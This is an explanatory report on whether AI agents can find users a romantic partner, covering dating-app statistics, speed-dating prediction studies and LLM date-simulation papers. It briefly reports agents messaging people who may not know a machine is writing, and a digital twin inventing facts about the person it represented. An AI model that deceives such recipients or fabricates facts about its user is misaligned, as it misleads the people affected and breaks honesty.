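# Can AI Agents Find Someone a Partner? Language Models on Open-Ended Social Tasks

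## The task and how often people manage it unaided

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it on a large amount of human writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Companies now connect the models to web browsers, email accounts and files, so users can give them goals instead of only asking questions. Some of these goals, such as finding a romantic partner, take months and depend on what other people want. Finding a partner is a useful test case because the task is familiar, but nobody can say exactly when it is finished.

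In June 2026 a Reddit user started a thread titled "Using Fable to get me a wife in 6 Months (AMA)", inviting questions about his plan to find a wife with the help of Claude Fable 5, then one of the newest models from the AI company Anthropic. Amanda Caswell described the plan in Tom's Guide's *A Reddit user gave an AI agent 6 months and $50,000*. He gave himself six months and $50,000, and had a subscription to Anthropic's Max plan. The model would be his "primary strategist". He would handle every real-world interaction himself, and the model would then review the conversations, recommend next steps and adjust the strategy. He also planned to give it access to his desktop so that it could manage parts of the work. Most of the replies were jokes, but the suggestion with the most votes was that he spend the money on becoming a healthier, happier and more interesting person.

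Days into the plan, on 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Jodie Cook wrote in the Bosnian version of her Forbes column, *Ovaj čovjek dao je AI agentu šest mjeseci i 50.000 dolara*, that the experiment stopped when the model went off and that nobody yet knows how the story will end. The claim that it stopped may be too strong. The gap lasted 19 days out of roughly 180, and from 20 July Anthropic included Fable 5 in all Max plans, the kind the man already had (Willison, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, 2026). He could have carried on, but neither Cook nor Caswell reports whether he did. Caswell's article of 25 June said the thread was more than 15 days old, so his six months run out around 9 or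 10 December 2026. No result seems to have reached the press by the start of that month.

### Adviser, assistant, delegate

In both headlines, the man gives the job to an "AI agent". Here, an agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or files. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. At each step, the software gives the model the goal and a record of everything so far, and the model writes out an action (open this page, send this email). The software then carries out the action and adds the result to the record.

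In a fully open-ended task, nobody gives the steps in advance and no fixed test can check success. Running a shop meets only the first condition. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with people doing the physical work. The instructions said that the model owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Nobody told the model which products to buy or what to charge, but its bank balance provided a running measure of success.

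Users vary in how much they hand over to AI, and most of what people call "AI dating" involves handing over little. The AI advises the user, who then does everything himself. Most of the Reddit plan works this way. A New Yorker called Kyle also used AI like this. He secretly recorded his conversations with the women he met and had Claude analyse what had gone well and badly. *Gick på 150 dejter* (Sällström, 2026) retells his story from a New York Times report, and *AI Dating Nightmare* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes him as a hedge fund manager.

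An assistant prepares actions that the user approves. Facebook Dating has one that takes requests such as "Find me a Brooklyn girl who loves live music, cats, and museums", an example that its product manager Neha Kumar gave to Fortune (2025). The user decides what to do about the people it finds. Meta, which owns Facebook, told the Los Angeles Times that roughly a million people in the United States and Canada use this assistant every day. The company's figure measures use and doesn't show how many of those people found a partner.

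A delegate acts in the user's place. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a December 2025 test of delegates that bought and sold goods for the company's employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they would sell and buy, and each employee's agent then advertised and haggled with the others. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, about $22 each, and the employees brought in the goods and swapped them. In dating, the best-known delegate belonged to Aleksandr Zhadan of Moscow. By his own account in Gizmodo's *This Guy Used ChatGPT to Talk to 5,000 Women on Tinder*, his program chatted with 5,239 women, scheduled more than 100 dates and found him his wife.

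The Reddit user wants to grant desktop access, which would move him along this scale. How far it moved him would depend on whether he approved each step. The more a user delegates, the easier it is to see what the agent did. With an adviser, every result also depends on the user's own looks, manners and stamina, so if he marries, it is hard to say how much credit the advice deserves. With a delegate, however, the recipient (the person whom the user or his agent contacts) is talking to a machine and may not know it.

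### How the task differs from a benchmark problem

Most of what researchers know about the ability of language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming. A computer can mark each answer in seconds by comparing it with the right one. Researchers can also reset a problem and run it many times to measure a model's reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds rather than whether it can succeed once.

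Very little of this carries over to the search for a partner, because nobody can repeat a first date under the same conditions. Zhadan's marriage shows that a search using a delegate can end in marriage. We can't tell from it how often that happens, because it is a single case and people whose programs talked to thousands of women without finding a partner have less reason to contact a journalist.

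Success also needs somebody else's consent, which can depend on the method. Unlike a mathematical proof, which is valid whoever produced it, a man may become less appealing to a woman when she learns that he had help. The New York Times spoke to two of the women Kyle dated. According to Sällström, one was shocked to learn that he had recorded her, and the other had stopped seeing him because she found his fixation on AI unattractive. In a post on X from August 2026, which NDTV's *Attached To Cron Job* (2026) covered, a user wrote that her best friend had left a boyfriend after discovering that an agent wrote his good-morning messages, his check-ins and his side of their arguments. (A cron job is a task that a computer runs on a schedule.) Nobody has verified the story, but it describes a possible failure that no benchmark would detect, since every message may have been good.

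Mistakes in social tasks are also harder to undo. An agent that breaks a program in a test can restore the earlier version, but it cannot take back a message to a stranger, and Kyle cannot make a woman forget hearing that he taped her. In Anthropic's office market, a bad bargain usually cost perhaps twenty dollars and left someone with an unwanted item such as a snowboard, and colleagues could always swap back. An agent might improve at finding a partner through trial and error, but a user who allows this is experimenting on real people, who are harmed by the agent's mistakes.

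### Where to set the bar

"Find me a partner" can mean at least five things. The weakest is a match, where two dating-app users have each shown interest in the other. The next four are a first date, a second date, a relationship that still exists six months later, and a relationship in which both people are content years later. The table shows whether Kyle and Zhadan met each standard, based on what they have told reporters.

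| Bar | Earliest time anyone can tell | Kyle (Claude as adviser) | Zhadan (program as delegate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Hours or days | Not reported | Passed thousands of times |
| First date | Days or weeks | Passed with about 80 women | Passed; over 100 dates |
| Second date | A week or two later | Passed; some 70 of 150 dates were repeats | Passed |
| Relationship at six months | Half a year after the first date | No sign of one; still single after a year | Passed; he married |
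| Satisfaction later | Years | Nothing to judge | Not reported |

Kyle went on 150 dates with about 80 women in a year, or nearly three dates a week. A company that sold dating advice and measured success by first dates could advertise his year as a success, but he didn't get what he wanted. First dates are a proxy measure here, an easily counted result that stands in for the goal, and an agent told to maximise them can do so by approaching everybody.

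Companies use "match" for their own suggestions, which adds some confusion. The Los Angeles Times followed Marie Lansley, a divorced San Franciscan who talked for about 15 minutes to the AI voice of the start-up Known. Weeks later the app presented her with a match and a written summary of why the two might suit each other. The man wasn't her type, and she did not want to pay the $15 that Known charges per date. Known calls this suggestion a match, but it doesn't meet the definition above because she had shown no interest.

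The Reddit user's own criterion, a wife within six months, has a different problem, because couples now usually take longer than that to marry. FlowingData's *The Relationship Timeline Continues to Stretch* charts the time from first meeting to romance, living together and marriage. It uses data from How Couples Meet and Stay Together, a national survey by the sociologists Michael Rosenfeld, Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen. Couples in the 1960s often moved in together and married at about the same time, whereas couples now commonly live together for years before marrying. Even if the model had introduced him to the right woman in the first week and the relationship had gone well, a typical modern couple would still be unmarried when the six months ended. His criterion would count that as a failure, though most people would call it a success, and it would count a quick wedding to someone unsuitable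 as a success.

The last bar, satisfaction, is the one people care about most, but research does not clearly show whether it depends on how a couple met. The World Economic Forum's *Two in five American couples now meet online* (2019) reports that Stanford researchers saw no link between how American couples meet and how often they break up, whereas a 2013 University of Chicago study found happier and longer marriages among Americans who had met online. A later comparison across many countries, reported by the Institute for Family Studies, found that people who had met their partner offline were on average more satisfied and felt more intimacy, passion and commitment. These findings do not flatly contradict one another, since breaking up and being less happy are different outcomes. They also all compare people who chose their own way of meeting, and those who turn to apps may differ from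 the rest in age, patience or how many single friends they have. The evidence does not yet justify assuming that a partner found through an app will prove better or worse than one found offline.

Satisfaction also changes over time, so a rating taken at six months would miss later shifts. The Pudding's *A love story* (2026) follows people who answered the Rosenfeld survey in 2017, 2020 and 2022. Many rated their relationship lower in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, than in 2017. People in excellent relationships were much more likely to say the pandemic had improved their relationship, while people in weaker ones were much more likely to say it had done damage. That gap was even wider in 2022.

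### What surveys show about meeting online

To judge whether an agent helped, we need to know the base rate, which is how often people in the same position succeed without one. Journalists most often cite the share of couples who met online, but that figure is less reliable than it seems.

Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen's survey is the usual source on how American couples meet. Quartz reported their estimate that around 40% of new couples first met online, about double the share in 2009. By the time Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, published *Dating through the decades*, the commonly cited figure was 60%. The same article says the researchers surveyed 3,510 people in 2017 and reached 2,107 of them again in 2020 and 1,722 in 2022. Only a few of those people had met a partner in any given recent year, so estimates of the recent rise in online meeting rest on small samples.

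A pseudonymous blogger, nuancepill, went through the data and counted them. The 40% for 2017 rests on 60 heterosexual respondents. The share then fell to 23–24% in the next two annual readings, jumped to 66% in 2020 and stood at 58% in 2021, and the people behind those last two figures numbered fewer than 40 in total. With so few, chance alone moves a percentage by about fifteen points in either direction. These were also the pandemic years, when it was hard to meet anybody in a bar. A blog is not a journal, but the objection is simple arithmetic on a public dataset, and other surveys bear it out:

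| Survey | Who | Share who met online |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All partnered Americans | 10% (20% of those aged 18–29) |
| American Perspectives Survey, 2022 | Met in the past year (112 people) | 26% |
| American Perspectives Survey, 2022 | Met 1–3 years earlier (202 people) | 30% |
| American Perspectives Survey, 2022 | Met 3–5 years earlier (210 people) | 27% |
| Swiss survey (Potarca, 2020) | Met in 2017–18 (413 people) | About 25% |

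The Pew and American Perspectives figures count dating sites and apps, while the Swiss figure also includes other online venues. Pew's 10% is low because it includes couples who met before the web existed. The others fall between a quarter and just under a third. The newest figure is in the same range. A 2025 study by The Knot, a wedding-planning company, found that 27% of recently married couples had first connected online, more than through friends, work or family. That figure is reported in a press release from a publisher of relationship reviews, *Why Americans Are Rethinking How They Meet Partners in 2026* (2026), and would deserve little weight on its own. The Pudding, which smooths the Rosenfeld data over five years, also finds that more couples now meet online than in any other single way. That seems right, but most couples probably do not meet online.

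About seven in ten couples still form in ways that leave an agent no profile to read or inbox to manage. Friends and family accounted for 23% of the past-year couples in the 2022 survey. An agent that works only through apps also reaches fewer people than its user may expect. Among single Americans aged 18 to 29 who were interested in dating, nuancepill reports from Pew's 2022 data, 67% of men had used online dating in the past year, compared with 38% of women, and only 18% of women were using it at the time. An adviser has an advantage here because its user can also apply the advice offline, for example at a running club.

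More seriously, none of these percentages should be treated as a base rate. They measure how many people with partners met them online, but the user needs to know how many people who look online find a partner, and how soon. If everyone in a town looked online, one in a hundred succeeded, and nobody met a partner any other way, the survey would still show that 100% of new couples had met online. Surveys of couples can't count the messages that got no reply, the matches that never led to a date, or the months people searched before giving up. Zhadan's figures come to about one date per 50 conversations, but they cover only one man using his program, not people who write their own messages.

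A fair comparison for the Reddit user is a man who spends the same money on a human matchmaker, rather than one who stays at home. Blaine Anderson, a matchmaker profiled by Fortune (2026), charges her clients, all of them men, between $35,000 and more than $100,000 for six months of work. The Reddit user's budget would have bought a human strategist for the six months he had in mind. Anderson sets her price by how easy she thinks it will be to find the client a match, which reflects how the base rate differs from one client to the next.

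### The arithmetic of first dates

A small formula shows what the missing numbers would do. The figures that follow are illustrative; no study supplies them.

Call q the chance that a given first date turns into a lasting relationship. The chance that it does not is 1 − q. If q is the same for each date and the dates do not influence one another, the chance that k of them all come to nothing is (1 − q) multiplied by itself k times, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

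1 − (1 − q)^k.

If q = 4% and the user goes on one first date a week for 26 weeks, the chance of not meeting a lasting partner is 0.96^26, or about 35%, so the chance of meeting one is about 65%. With q = 8%, that chance rises to about 89%.

| Chance per first date (q) | 13 first dates | 26 first dates | 52 first dates | 80 first dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 23% | 41% | 55% |
| 2% | 23% | 41% | 65% | 80% |
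| 4% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 96% |
| 8% | 66% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

If q is 4%, about two users in three would succeed without AI, so a success story on Reddit is limited evidence that the advice worked. Suppose that good advice doubles q from 4% to 8%. A man would then have an 89% chance of finding somebody within 26 dates if the advice works and a 65% chance if it is worthless, so his success favours the advice by odds of only about 1.4 to 1. His failure would be stronger evidence, at roughly 3 to 1 against the advice. The formula also leaves out a delay, because it counts dates that lead to a lasting relationship, and nobody can know in week 26 whether a date in week 25 will do so.

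Kyle's record offers a rough check on the 4% guess. At that rate, 80 first dates would produce a partner with a probability of 96%, but he has none. Either he was very unlucky or his q was lower. At 2%, a run like his would happen about one time in five, and at 1%, nearly one time in two. His case may not be typical, because his secret recordings probably didn't help, he may have turned down women who liked him, and newspapers don't write about men who find a partner after a few dates. A similar selection effect applies to anyone with a long record of dates. People with a high q tend to find partners early and leave the pool, so those who reach 80 dates mostly have a low q.

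The formula overstates the average user's chances for the same reason. Suppose q averages 4% across users, but is 8% for half of them and 0% for the other half. After 26 dates, 89% of the first half and none of the second have found a partner. That is 44% overall, while the formula with q = 4% gives 65%. Variation among the women a man meets doesn't cause this error. If each new date is equally likely to be with a woman with whom he has an 8% chance or one with whom he has none, his chance per date is still 4%, and the formula's 65% is correct.

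The main promised benefit of agents is more matches, and the formula shows when more matches help. The number of dates, k, is either the number of people willing to meet the user or the number of evenings he has free, whichever is smaller. A man who finds one willing person a fortnight goes on 13 dates in half a year, and an agent that doubles the supply raises his chance from 41% to 65%. Once he has a date every week and no other free evenings, further matches don't help, because he still goes on only 26 first dates. In practice the limit is lower, because a date that goes well leads to others with the same person, which also take up evenings. Kyle spent nearly half of his 150 evenings seeing someone again.

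An agent can raise the ceiling a little by saving the user time. The average user of a dating app spends more than 50 minutes a day swiping, or about six hours a week, according to a Forbes Health survey that Fortune cites. If an agent did the swiping and the user spent those hours on a second weekly date, k would double to 52 and his chance would rise to 88%, almost the same as if q doubled. This is the best case, because minutes saved throughout the day don't easily add up to a free evening, and a second weekly date takes energy as well as time.

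Better selection has a much higher ceiling, if it has one. The man in the earlier example is equally likely to meet a woman with whom he has an 8% chance and one with whom he has none. If an agent could tell them apart before the date, he would spend every evening with a woman from the first group, q would double to 8%, and his overall chance across the same 26 evenings would be 89%. An agent that picked correctly three times in four would bring q to 6% and his overall chance to 80%. Extra matches regain some value in this case because a larger pool gives the agent more to choose from, but they don't help if the agent chooses no better than chance. All of this depends on whether anything visible before a first date predicts how two people will get on.

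## Learning what the user wants and predicting who will suit them

The agent first asks the user what kind of partner he wants. Psychologists call his answer a stated preference. They infer his revealed preferences by checking which qualities correlate with how much he likes the people he has met. A man who says looks hardly matter but falls only for good-looking women has a weak stated preference for looks and a strong revealed one. The agent can learn stated preferences by asking, but how a date goes depends on the revealed ones.

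### What people say they want

In 2005 and 2007, the psychologists Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel ran speed-dating events for university students. The students filled in a long questionnaire about themselves and their ideal partner, and a week or two later each had four-minute dates with about a dozen people. In studies of this kind, stated preferences have predicted attraction poorly. According to the summary in Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), a woman who asks for an outgoing man is no more attracted to men who describe themselves as outgoing than to other men. Similarity predicts attraction little better. People who share interests are no more likely to be attracted to each other than people who don't.

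A much larger study found more support for stated preferences. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024), 10,358 people in 43 countries rated on a scale from 1 to 11 how desirable 35 qualities would be in an ideal partner. People in a relationship then rated their partner on the same qualities, and single people rated whoever they would most like to be with. Everyone then reported how strongly they felt about the person they had rated.

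People whose real partner fits their wishes better also have stronger feelings for that partner, with an effect of 0.37 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But this figure would be high even if individual wishes made no difference, because nearly everybody wants someone loyal and honest, and people who adore their partner tend to call that partner loyal and honest. The researchers therefore subtracted the average rating of each quality from each person's rating. For example, the average participant rated ambition at about 8 and religiousness at about 5, so someone who answers 6 and 9 cares less than average about ambition (−2) and more about religion (+4). The researchers adjusted the ratings of the real partners in the same way and compared only these differences.

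The effect then fell to 0.19, or just under 4% of the variation in people's feelings. In a further analysis, the researchers compared each person's distinctive wishes with the wishes that everybody shares. The shared ideal had an effect of 0.34, and the distinctive wishes had an effect of 0.11. An agent that asked its user nothing and looked for the sort of person most people want would therefore predict the user's feelings better than one that relied only on the user's distinctive wishes.

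Stated preferences for single qualities predict even less. On average, feeling is 0.27 higher when a quality is rated one standard deviation higher (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely ratings spread). This rises to about 0.31 among people whose stated desire for that quality is one standard deviation above average. The agent therefore learns very little about how much weight to give a quality such as humour by asking people how much they want it. Religion is the clearest exception, with an increase of 0.13 instead of 0.04, so an agent should ask about it.

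People also misjudge which qualities matter to them. Eastwick and colleagues ranked the 35 qualities twice, once by how desirable people said they were and once by how closely they went along with real feelings:

| Quality | Rank when people say what they want | Rank by link to actual feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 1 | 2 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
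| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Attractive | 16 | 8 |
| Confident | 17 | 26 |
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |

An agent can't reliably learn from a profile whether someone is a good lover or smells good, two of the qualities that rise furthest. Women in the study also rated earning potential as more important than men did (8.7 against 7.5 out of 11), but it was no more strongly correlated with women's feelings than with men's.

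These results come from people who rated both the qualities of someone they already knew and their own feelings about that person. Someone in love may see a partner as more adventurous than a stranger would. People may also revise their ideals to suit the partner they have. To check for such revision, the researchers surveyed 1,585 Americans twice, about three and a half months apart. Of these, 189 were single at first and had a partner by the second survey. The ideals they had given while single still predicted how they felt about the new partner, with an effect of 0.24. Among the 687 who stayed single, earlier ideals had no relation to how they felt about the person they most desired (0.01). A user's stated ideals may therefore help predict how he will feel once he is in a relationship, but be of little use in predicting whom he will be keen on before it starts.

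### The parts of liking

It helps to split liking into parts. Some people like nearly everyone they meet, and others like hardly anyone. Some people are popular with nearly everyone who meets them. What remains is pair-specific attraction, the part of one person's liking for another that neither the chooser's general tendency nor the target's popularity explains. In symbols, one person's liking for another is

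average liking + chooser's tendency + target's popularity + pair-specific attraction.

Suppose that three men each meet three women and rate them from 1 to 9 (the numbers are invented):

| | Dina | Eve | Fay | His average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Carl | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Her average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The overall average rating is 5. Adam rates women one point higher than the average man does, and Fay gets one point less than the average woman. We would therefore expect him to give her 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, but he gives her 7. The extra two points are his pair-specific attraction to her.

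A matcher that used only the women's popularity would send all three men to Dina. Their average liking would be 6, compared with 5 for random pairings, and two of the men would be competing for a woman who isn't their favourite. A matcher that also used the pair-specific part would send Adam to Fay, Ben to Dina and Carl to Eve. The average would rise to 7, and no two men would compete for the same woman. Dating services that promise a match chosen for a particular customer are promising to predict this pair-specific part. The table shows only how much the men like the women, but a real match also requires the women to like the men.

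### What questionnaires predicted about strangers

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel used data from the speed-dating events, which involved 163 students in 2005 and 187 in 2007, nearly all about 20 years old. Before the events, the students answered questions about their personality, values, well-being, attachment style, self-rated attractiveness and preferences in a partner. Their answers gave 182 measures for the 2005 group and 112 for the 2007 group. After each four-minute date, the students rated how much they liked the other person, how sexually attracted they were to them and how likely they were to say yes to them.

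The researchers tried to predict these ratings with a random forest, a machine-learning method that builds thousands of decision trees, each from a random selection of people and questions, and averages their answers. It tests each tree on the people left out of that tree's selection. The method can also find combinations of two people's answers that nobody thought to look for, such as outgoing men appealing mainly to women with low self-esteem. It therefore had a fair chance of detecting any such combination that affected attraction.

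| Part of liking | Share of all variation in liking | How much of it the questionnaires explained | How much of it impressions after the date explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser's tendency | 12–14% | 5–18% | 72–83% |
| Target's popularity | 23–26% | 18–27% | 92–94% |
| Pair-specific attraction | 31–36% | −5% to 1% | 16–29% |

The remaining 27–32% of the variation is measurement error. A negative figure means that the forest did worse than predicting the same average score for every pair. Pair-specific attraction was the largest part of liking, and the questionnaires explained essentially none of it. When the researchers built a forest on the 2005 students and applied it to the 2007 students, its predictions of popularity correlated with the real values at 0.26. Its predictions of pair-specific attraction correlated at −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women. Multiplying the first two columns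 of figures shows that, in total, the questionnaires students filled in beforehand explained roughly 7% of the variation in how much they liked one another.

The researchers checked in two ways whether the method itself was at fault. They created artificial data in which certain combinations of traits did cause attraction, and the forests detected them. They also gave the forests the students' impressions from just after each date, and these explained 16–29% of pair-specific attraction, with a feeling of chemistry as the best predictor. The students reported chemistry and desire on the same two-minute form, so part of that figure probably comes from measuring one feeling twice.

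On this evidence, a matcher that sees only profiles can estimate who is generally popular. This helps a user somewhat, because he will probably like popular women more than unpopular ones. But he also needs them to like him, and other men's agents would recommend the same women. The agent could instead look for women who tend to like the men they meet, which the questionnaires predicted slightly. These two aims conflict, however. Joel and colleagues cite earlier research in which physically attractive people were both more desired and choosier.

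The study leaves room for better predictions. The students were close in age and attended university together, which removed some of the most obvious sources of compatibility. In a pool of people aged 20 to 60, age alone would predict much of who is attracted to whom, and religion and social background might too. An agent should use these, but dating apps already have filters for some of them. The study also used no photographs, although they would probably help most in predicting who is popular. The researchers also mention that pair-specific attraction may come from a great many combinations of traits, each with a tiny effect. Detecting those effects would take many thousands of participants, and the study had 350.

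### What predicts whether couples stay happy

Most users ultimately care less about first impressions than about being content in a relationship, and a matcher might predict contentment well even if it predicts initial attraction badly. Joel, Eastwick and many co-authors studied contentment in *Machine Learning Uncovers the Most Robust Self-Report Predictors of Relationship Quality* (2020). They pooled 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering more than 11,000 couples followed over time, and again used random forests.

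What people said about the relationship itself, such as whether they felt appreciated and whether their partner seemed committed, explained up to 45% of the variation in satisfaction at the start of a study and up to 18% at the end. Facts about the individuals, such as depression, general satisfaction with life and insecurity in close relationships, explained up to 21% at the start and up to 12% at the end. A person's own answers predicted two to four times as much as their partner's answers. The questionnaires predicted little about which couples would grow happier or unhappier during a study.

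The best of these predictors don't exist until two people are a couple, so a matcher reading profiles cannot use them. The individual traits exist beforehand, but they mostly indicate how happy the user is likely to be with any partner. This gives some support to the most popular advice in the Reddit thread, that the man spend his $50,000 on becoming healthier and happier. The support is limited because a correlation between contentment with life and with a partner doesn't prove that improving one would improve the other.

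The partners in all of these couples had also already chosen each other, so the data cannot show how Adam would have fared with a woman he never dated. To find that out, researchers would have to question single people and then follow them into several relationships. In 2017, Joel and colleagues knew of no study that had measured people before they met and then followed them as couples.

### Simulated dates and digital twins

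A language model can also use two people's profiles to play both of them on a date, then judge from the conversation whether they would suit each other. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) tried this on real speed-dating records. *RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) put simulated versions of existing couples through events such as a relocation or a serious argument. *Swipe Left, or Right?* (Li, 2025), a University of Chicago master's thesis, built a mock dating app on which agents chose partners from among themselves.

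| Test | Real data behind it | Comparison | Score | Real outcome predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues, speed dating | 8,378 dates among 552 people | Logistic regression | AUC 0.60 against 0.61 | Whether both people said yes |
| Shang and colleagues, divorce | 170 couples, 54 questions each | Logistic regression | AUC 0.92 against 1.00 | Whether the couple was married or divorced |
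| Yue and colleagues | 101 couples followed for two years | The same task without simulated scenes | 64.4% right against 48.5% | Whether the couple stayed together |
| Li | 760 OkCupid profiles | No comparison with real users' choices | None | None |

Logistic regression is a standard statistical formula that weights each of a person's answers and adds them up. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The software did no better than logistic regression on the speed-dating test, the only test that, like the agent's task, required it to predict what would happen between strangers.

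The paper's claim that its method beats simpler ones rests on another measure, F1, which combines how many of the predicted matches were real with how many of the real matches the method found. The simulation scored 0.67, barely above logistic regression's 0.66. If half the pairs in a test are matches, a program that answers "match" every time also scores 0.67. When information from the dates themselves was added, the simulation's F1 stayed at 0.67 while logistic regression's fell to 0.61. Extra information should not make a good prediction worse, so gaps of a few hundredths are probably noise.

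An AUC of 0.60 is better than guessing. In the earlier example, where half the women are possible partners and half are not, an agent that picked correctly 60% of the time would raise the user's chance over 26 dates from 65% to about 72%. But a method can reach an AUC of 0.60 just by recognising popular people, and Shang and colleagues did not separate popularity from attraction specific to a pair.

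A more basic reason to doubt that simulation helps is that the simulated date contains no information about the two people beyond what was already in their profiles. Everything else in the conversation comes from the model's general knowledge of how people behave. If attraction does come from thousands of tiny combinations of traits, a model trained on a great deal of writing about love affairs might have learned patterns that data from 350 students could never reveal. The speed-dating result shows no sign of this, but the conversations came from Mistral-Nemo, a small model well behind the best ones of 2026.

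The method also needs details that the profile lacks. Shang and colleagues gave a model each participant's demographic facts, interests, ratings of their own qualities and preferences in a partner. The model expanded these into a description of 300 to 500 words, including life goals and conversational style, and had to make up much of what the data didn't cover. Digital twins, models instructed to speak and choose as a particular person would, share this weakness. WIRED reported in April 2026 that a twin from Pixel Societies invented facts about the reporter it represented. If a conversation between Adam's twin and Fay's twin goes well because Adam's twin describes a sailing trip he never took, that is no evidence that Adam and Fay would get along.

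Shang and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that the predicted matches approach the best possible ones as the simulated people come to behave more like the real ones. The proof assumes that a few critical moments decide how a relationship turns out and that people react to those moments consistently. More importantly, nothing in the proof supports the disputed claim that a profile holds enough information to simulate someone accurately.

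RELATE-Sim has the most encouraging results, but it studied couples who were already together. Its personas drew on questionnaires in which partners described how they handled conflict, what caused tension and how they saw each other. No agent could have that information about two strangers. The software ran five simulations for each couple, each a sequence of scenes in which the partners chose among three or four possible reactions. It then took the most common prediction of whether they would stay together, which was right for 65 of the 101 couples. Predictions from the personas alone were right for 49, slightly fewer than expected from random guessing, so that baseline is easy to beat. If two-thirds of the couples stayed together, always predicting "together" would have been more accurate than the simulation.

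The divorce test by Shang and colleagues has a similar problem. Its 54 questions already covered how couples resolved conflicts and how well they understood each other. Logistic regression on the answers separated the married from the divorced almost perfectly, so acting out scenes from the marriages added nothing.

Li's thesis is about a different risk, that of letting an agent choose on the user's behalf. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the part of 760 real OkCupid users, based on their profiles, and made more than 80,000 simulated evaluations without seeing photographs. Li cites earlier findings that models tend to approve options presented one at a time, so each agent had to pick one candidate from a batch or reject the whole batch. An agent that swiped through profiles one by one might approve nearly everyone.

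The agents' choices favoured education. Agents playing women gave weight to men's income, and agents playing men gave weight to women's age. Li takes these patterns as a sign that the model reproduces human mate choice, but the thesis doesn't compare the agents' choices with those of the people whose profiles it used. Because the model learned from writing, it may have learned what people say attracts them more readily than what does. In the worldwide study, women rated earning potential as more important than men did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers looked at how women felt about actual people. This is only a suspicion, because that study concerned people who already knew each other, and strangers reading profiles may well attend to income.

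### Would richer data help?

Defenders of AI matchmaking can answer that questionnaires from 2005 are a weak source of information. A modern agent could interview the user for hours, read years of his messages, and ask him how each date went. It would learn different things from each.

A long interview mostly yields more detailed stated preferences, so it has the same weaknesses. The San Franciscan who talked to Known's AI voice for about 15 minutes was still matched with a man who wasn't her type, though this is only one case and a longer talk might have worked better. Interviews seem most useful for the few matters on which people differ sharply and know what they want. Religion is one, according to the worldwide study, and whether someone wants children is probably another. Ruling out hopeless pairs this way spares people wasted dates, even if the agent can't rank the pairs that remain.

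Feedback after dates is more promising in principle, because it lets the agent learn what the user responds to instead of what he says he wants. But it accumulates slowly. Eastwick and colleagues had each participant rate four people, and used these ratings to estimate how much individuals differ in the weight they give to a quality. For an average quality, these differences accounted for about 3% of the variation in feelings, and they did not exceed 5% for any quality. This means one person's weight typically differs from the average by roughly 0.18, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relation. After 26 dates, chance alone shifts a measured correlation by about 1/√26, or 0.2, in either direction. So after half a year of weekly dates, the agent could not tell whether its user cares unusually much about ambition or just had a few good evenings with ambitious women. An agent that looked at 35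 qualities would almost certainly find several patterns that were due only to chance.

Many users would produce even less feedback than that. In *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2021), 208 single people reported on 1,065 potential partners over seven months, or about five each. A company can pool feedback from many users, which may reveal patterns that hold for types of people. An agent can also learn from the thousands of profiles its user swipes on, but swipes show which photographs he likes and are only a proxy for how he will feel about someone in person.

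Messages between two people who have matched are the earliest data about the pair. Adam and Fay's messages to each other may contain information that neither profile does. The speed-dating study suggests that a short video call would provide more, since impressions formed in four minutes together predicted pair-specific attraction when answers to a 30-minute questionnaire could not. But the agent gets this information after it has chosen Fay, so it helps with deciding whether the two should meet or meet again. An agent that relied on it would arrange many brief calls and spend less effort on picking the ideal person in advance.

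A fairly simple experiment could show whether any of these data predict who suits whom. The matcher would pair a large group of people using everything it knew. The experimenters would take a random half of those pairs and shuffle the partners within it, while still meeting everyone's obvious requirements, such as age and religion. Nobody would know whether the matcher or the shuffle had chosen their date. The people in both halves would be equally popular and choosy on average, so if the matcher's pairs wanted a second date more often, the pairings themselves would have to be the cause.

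The experiment would need to be big. Suppose 30% of the shuffled dates led to a second date and the matcher raised this to 35%. The experimenters would need about 1,400 dates in each half, or 2,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. A large dating company could arrange that many within weeks, but one person going on one date a week would need more than fifty years.

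## Using dating apps and other websites over many steps

Even an agent that chooses people well has to reach them through software designed for humans. A dating app shows a stack of photographs, a few lines of text and some buttons. An assistant or delegate has to read the screen, press the right button and notice what happened, over hundreds of steps.

### How an agent works a screen

An agent that operates a screen runs in the usual loop, and the software shows the model a new screenshot before each action. In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), phone agents that saw only the screen could choose from six actions: tap a point, type, swipe, return to the home screen, wait, or stop with an answer. Liking one profile could easily take such an agent five steps. It might scroll to the second photograph, scroll on to the text, tap the heart, close an advertisement for the paid version,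 and check that the next profile has appeared.

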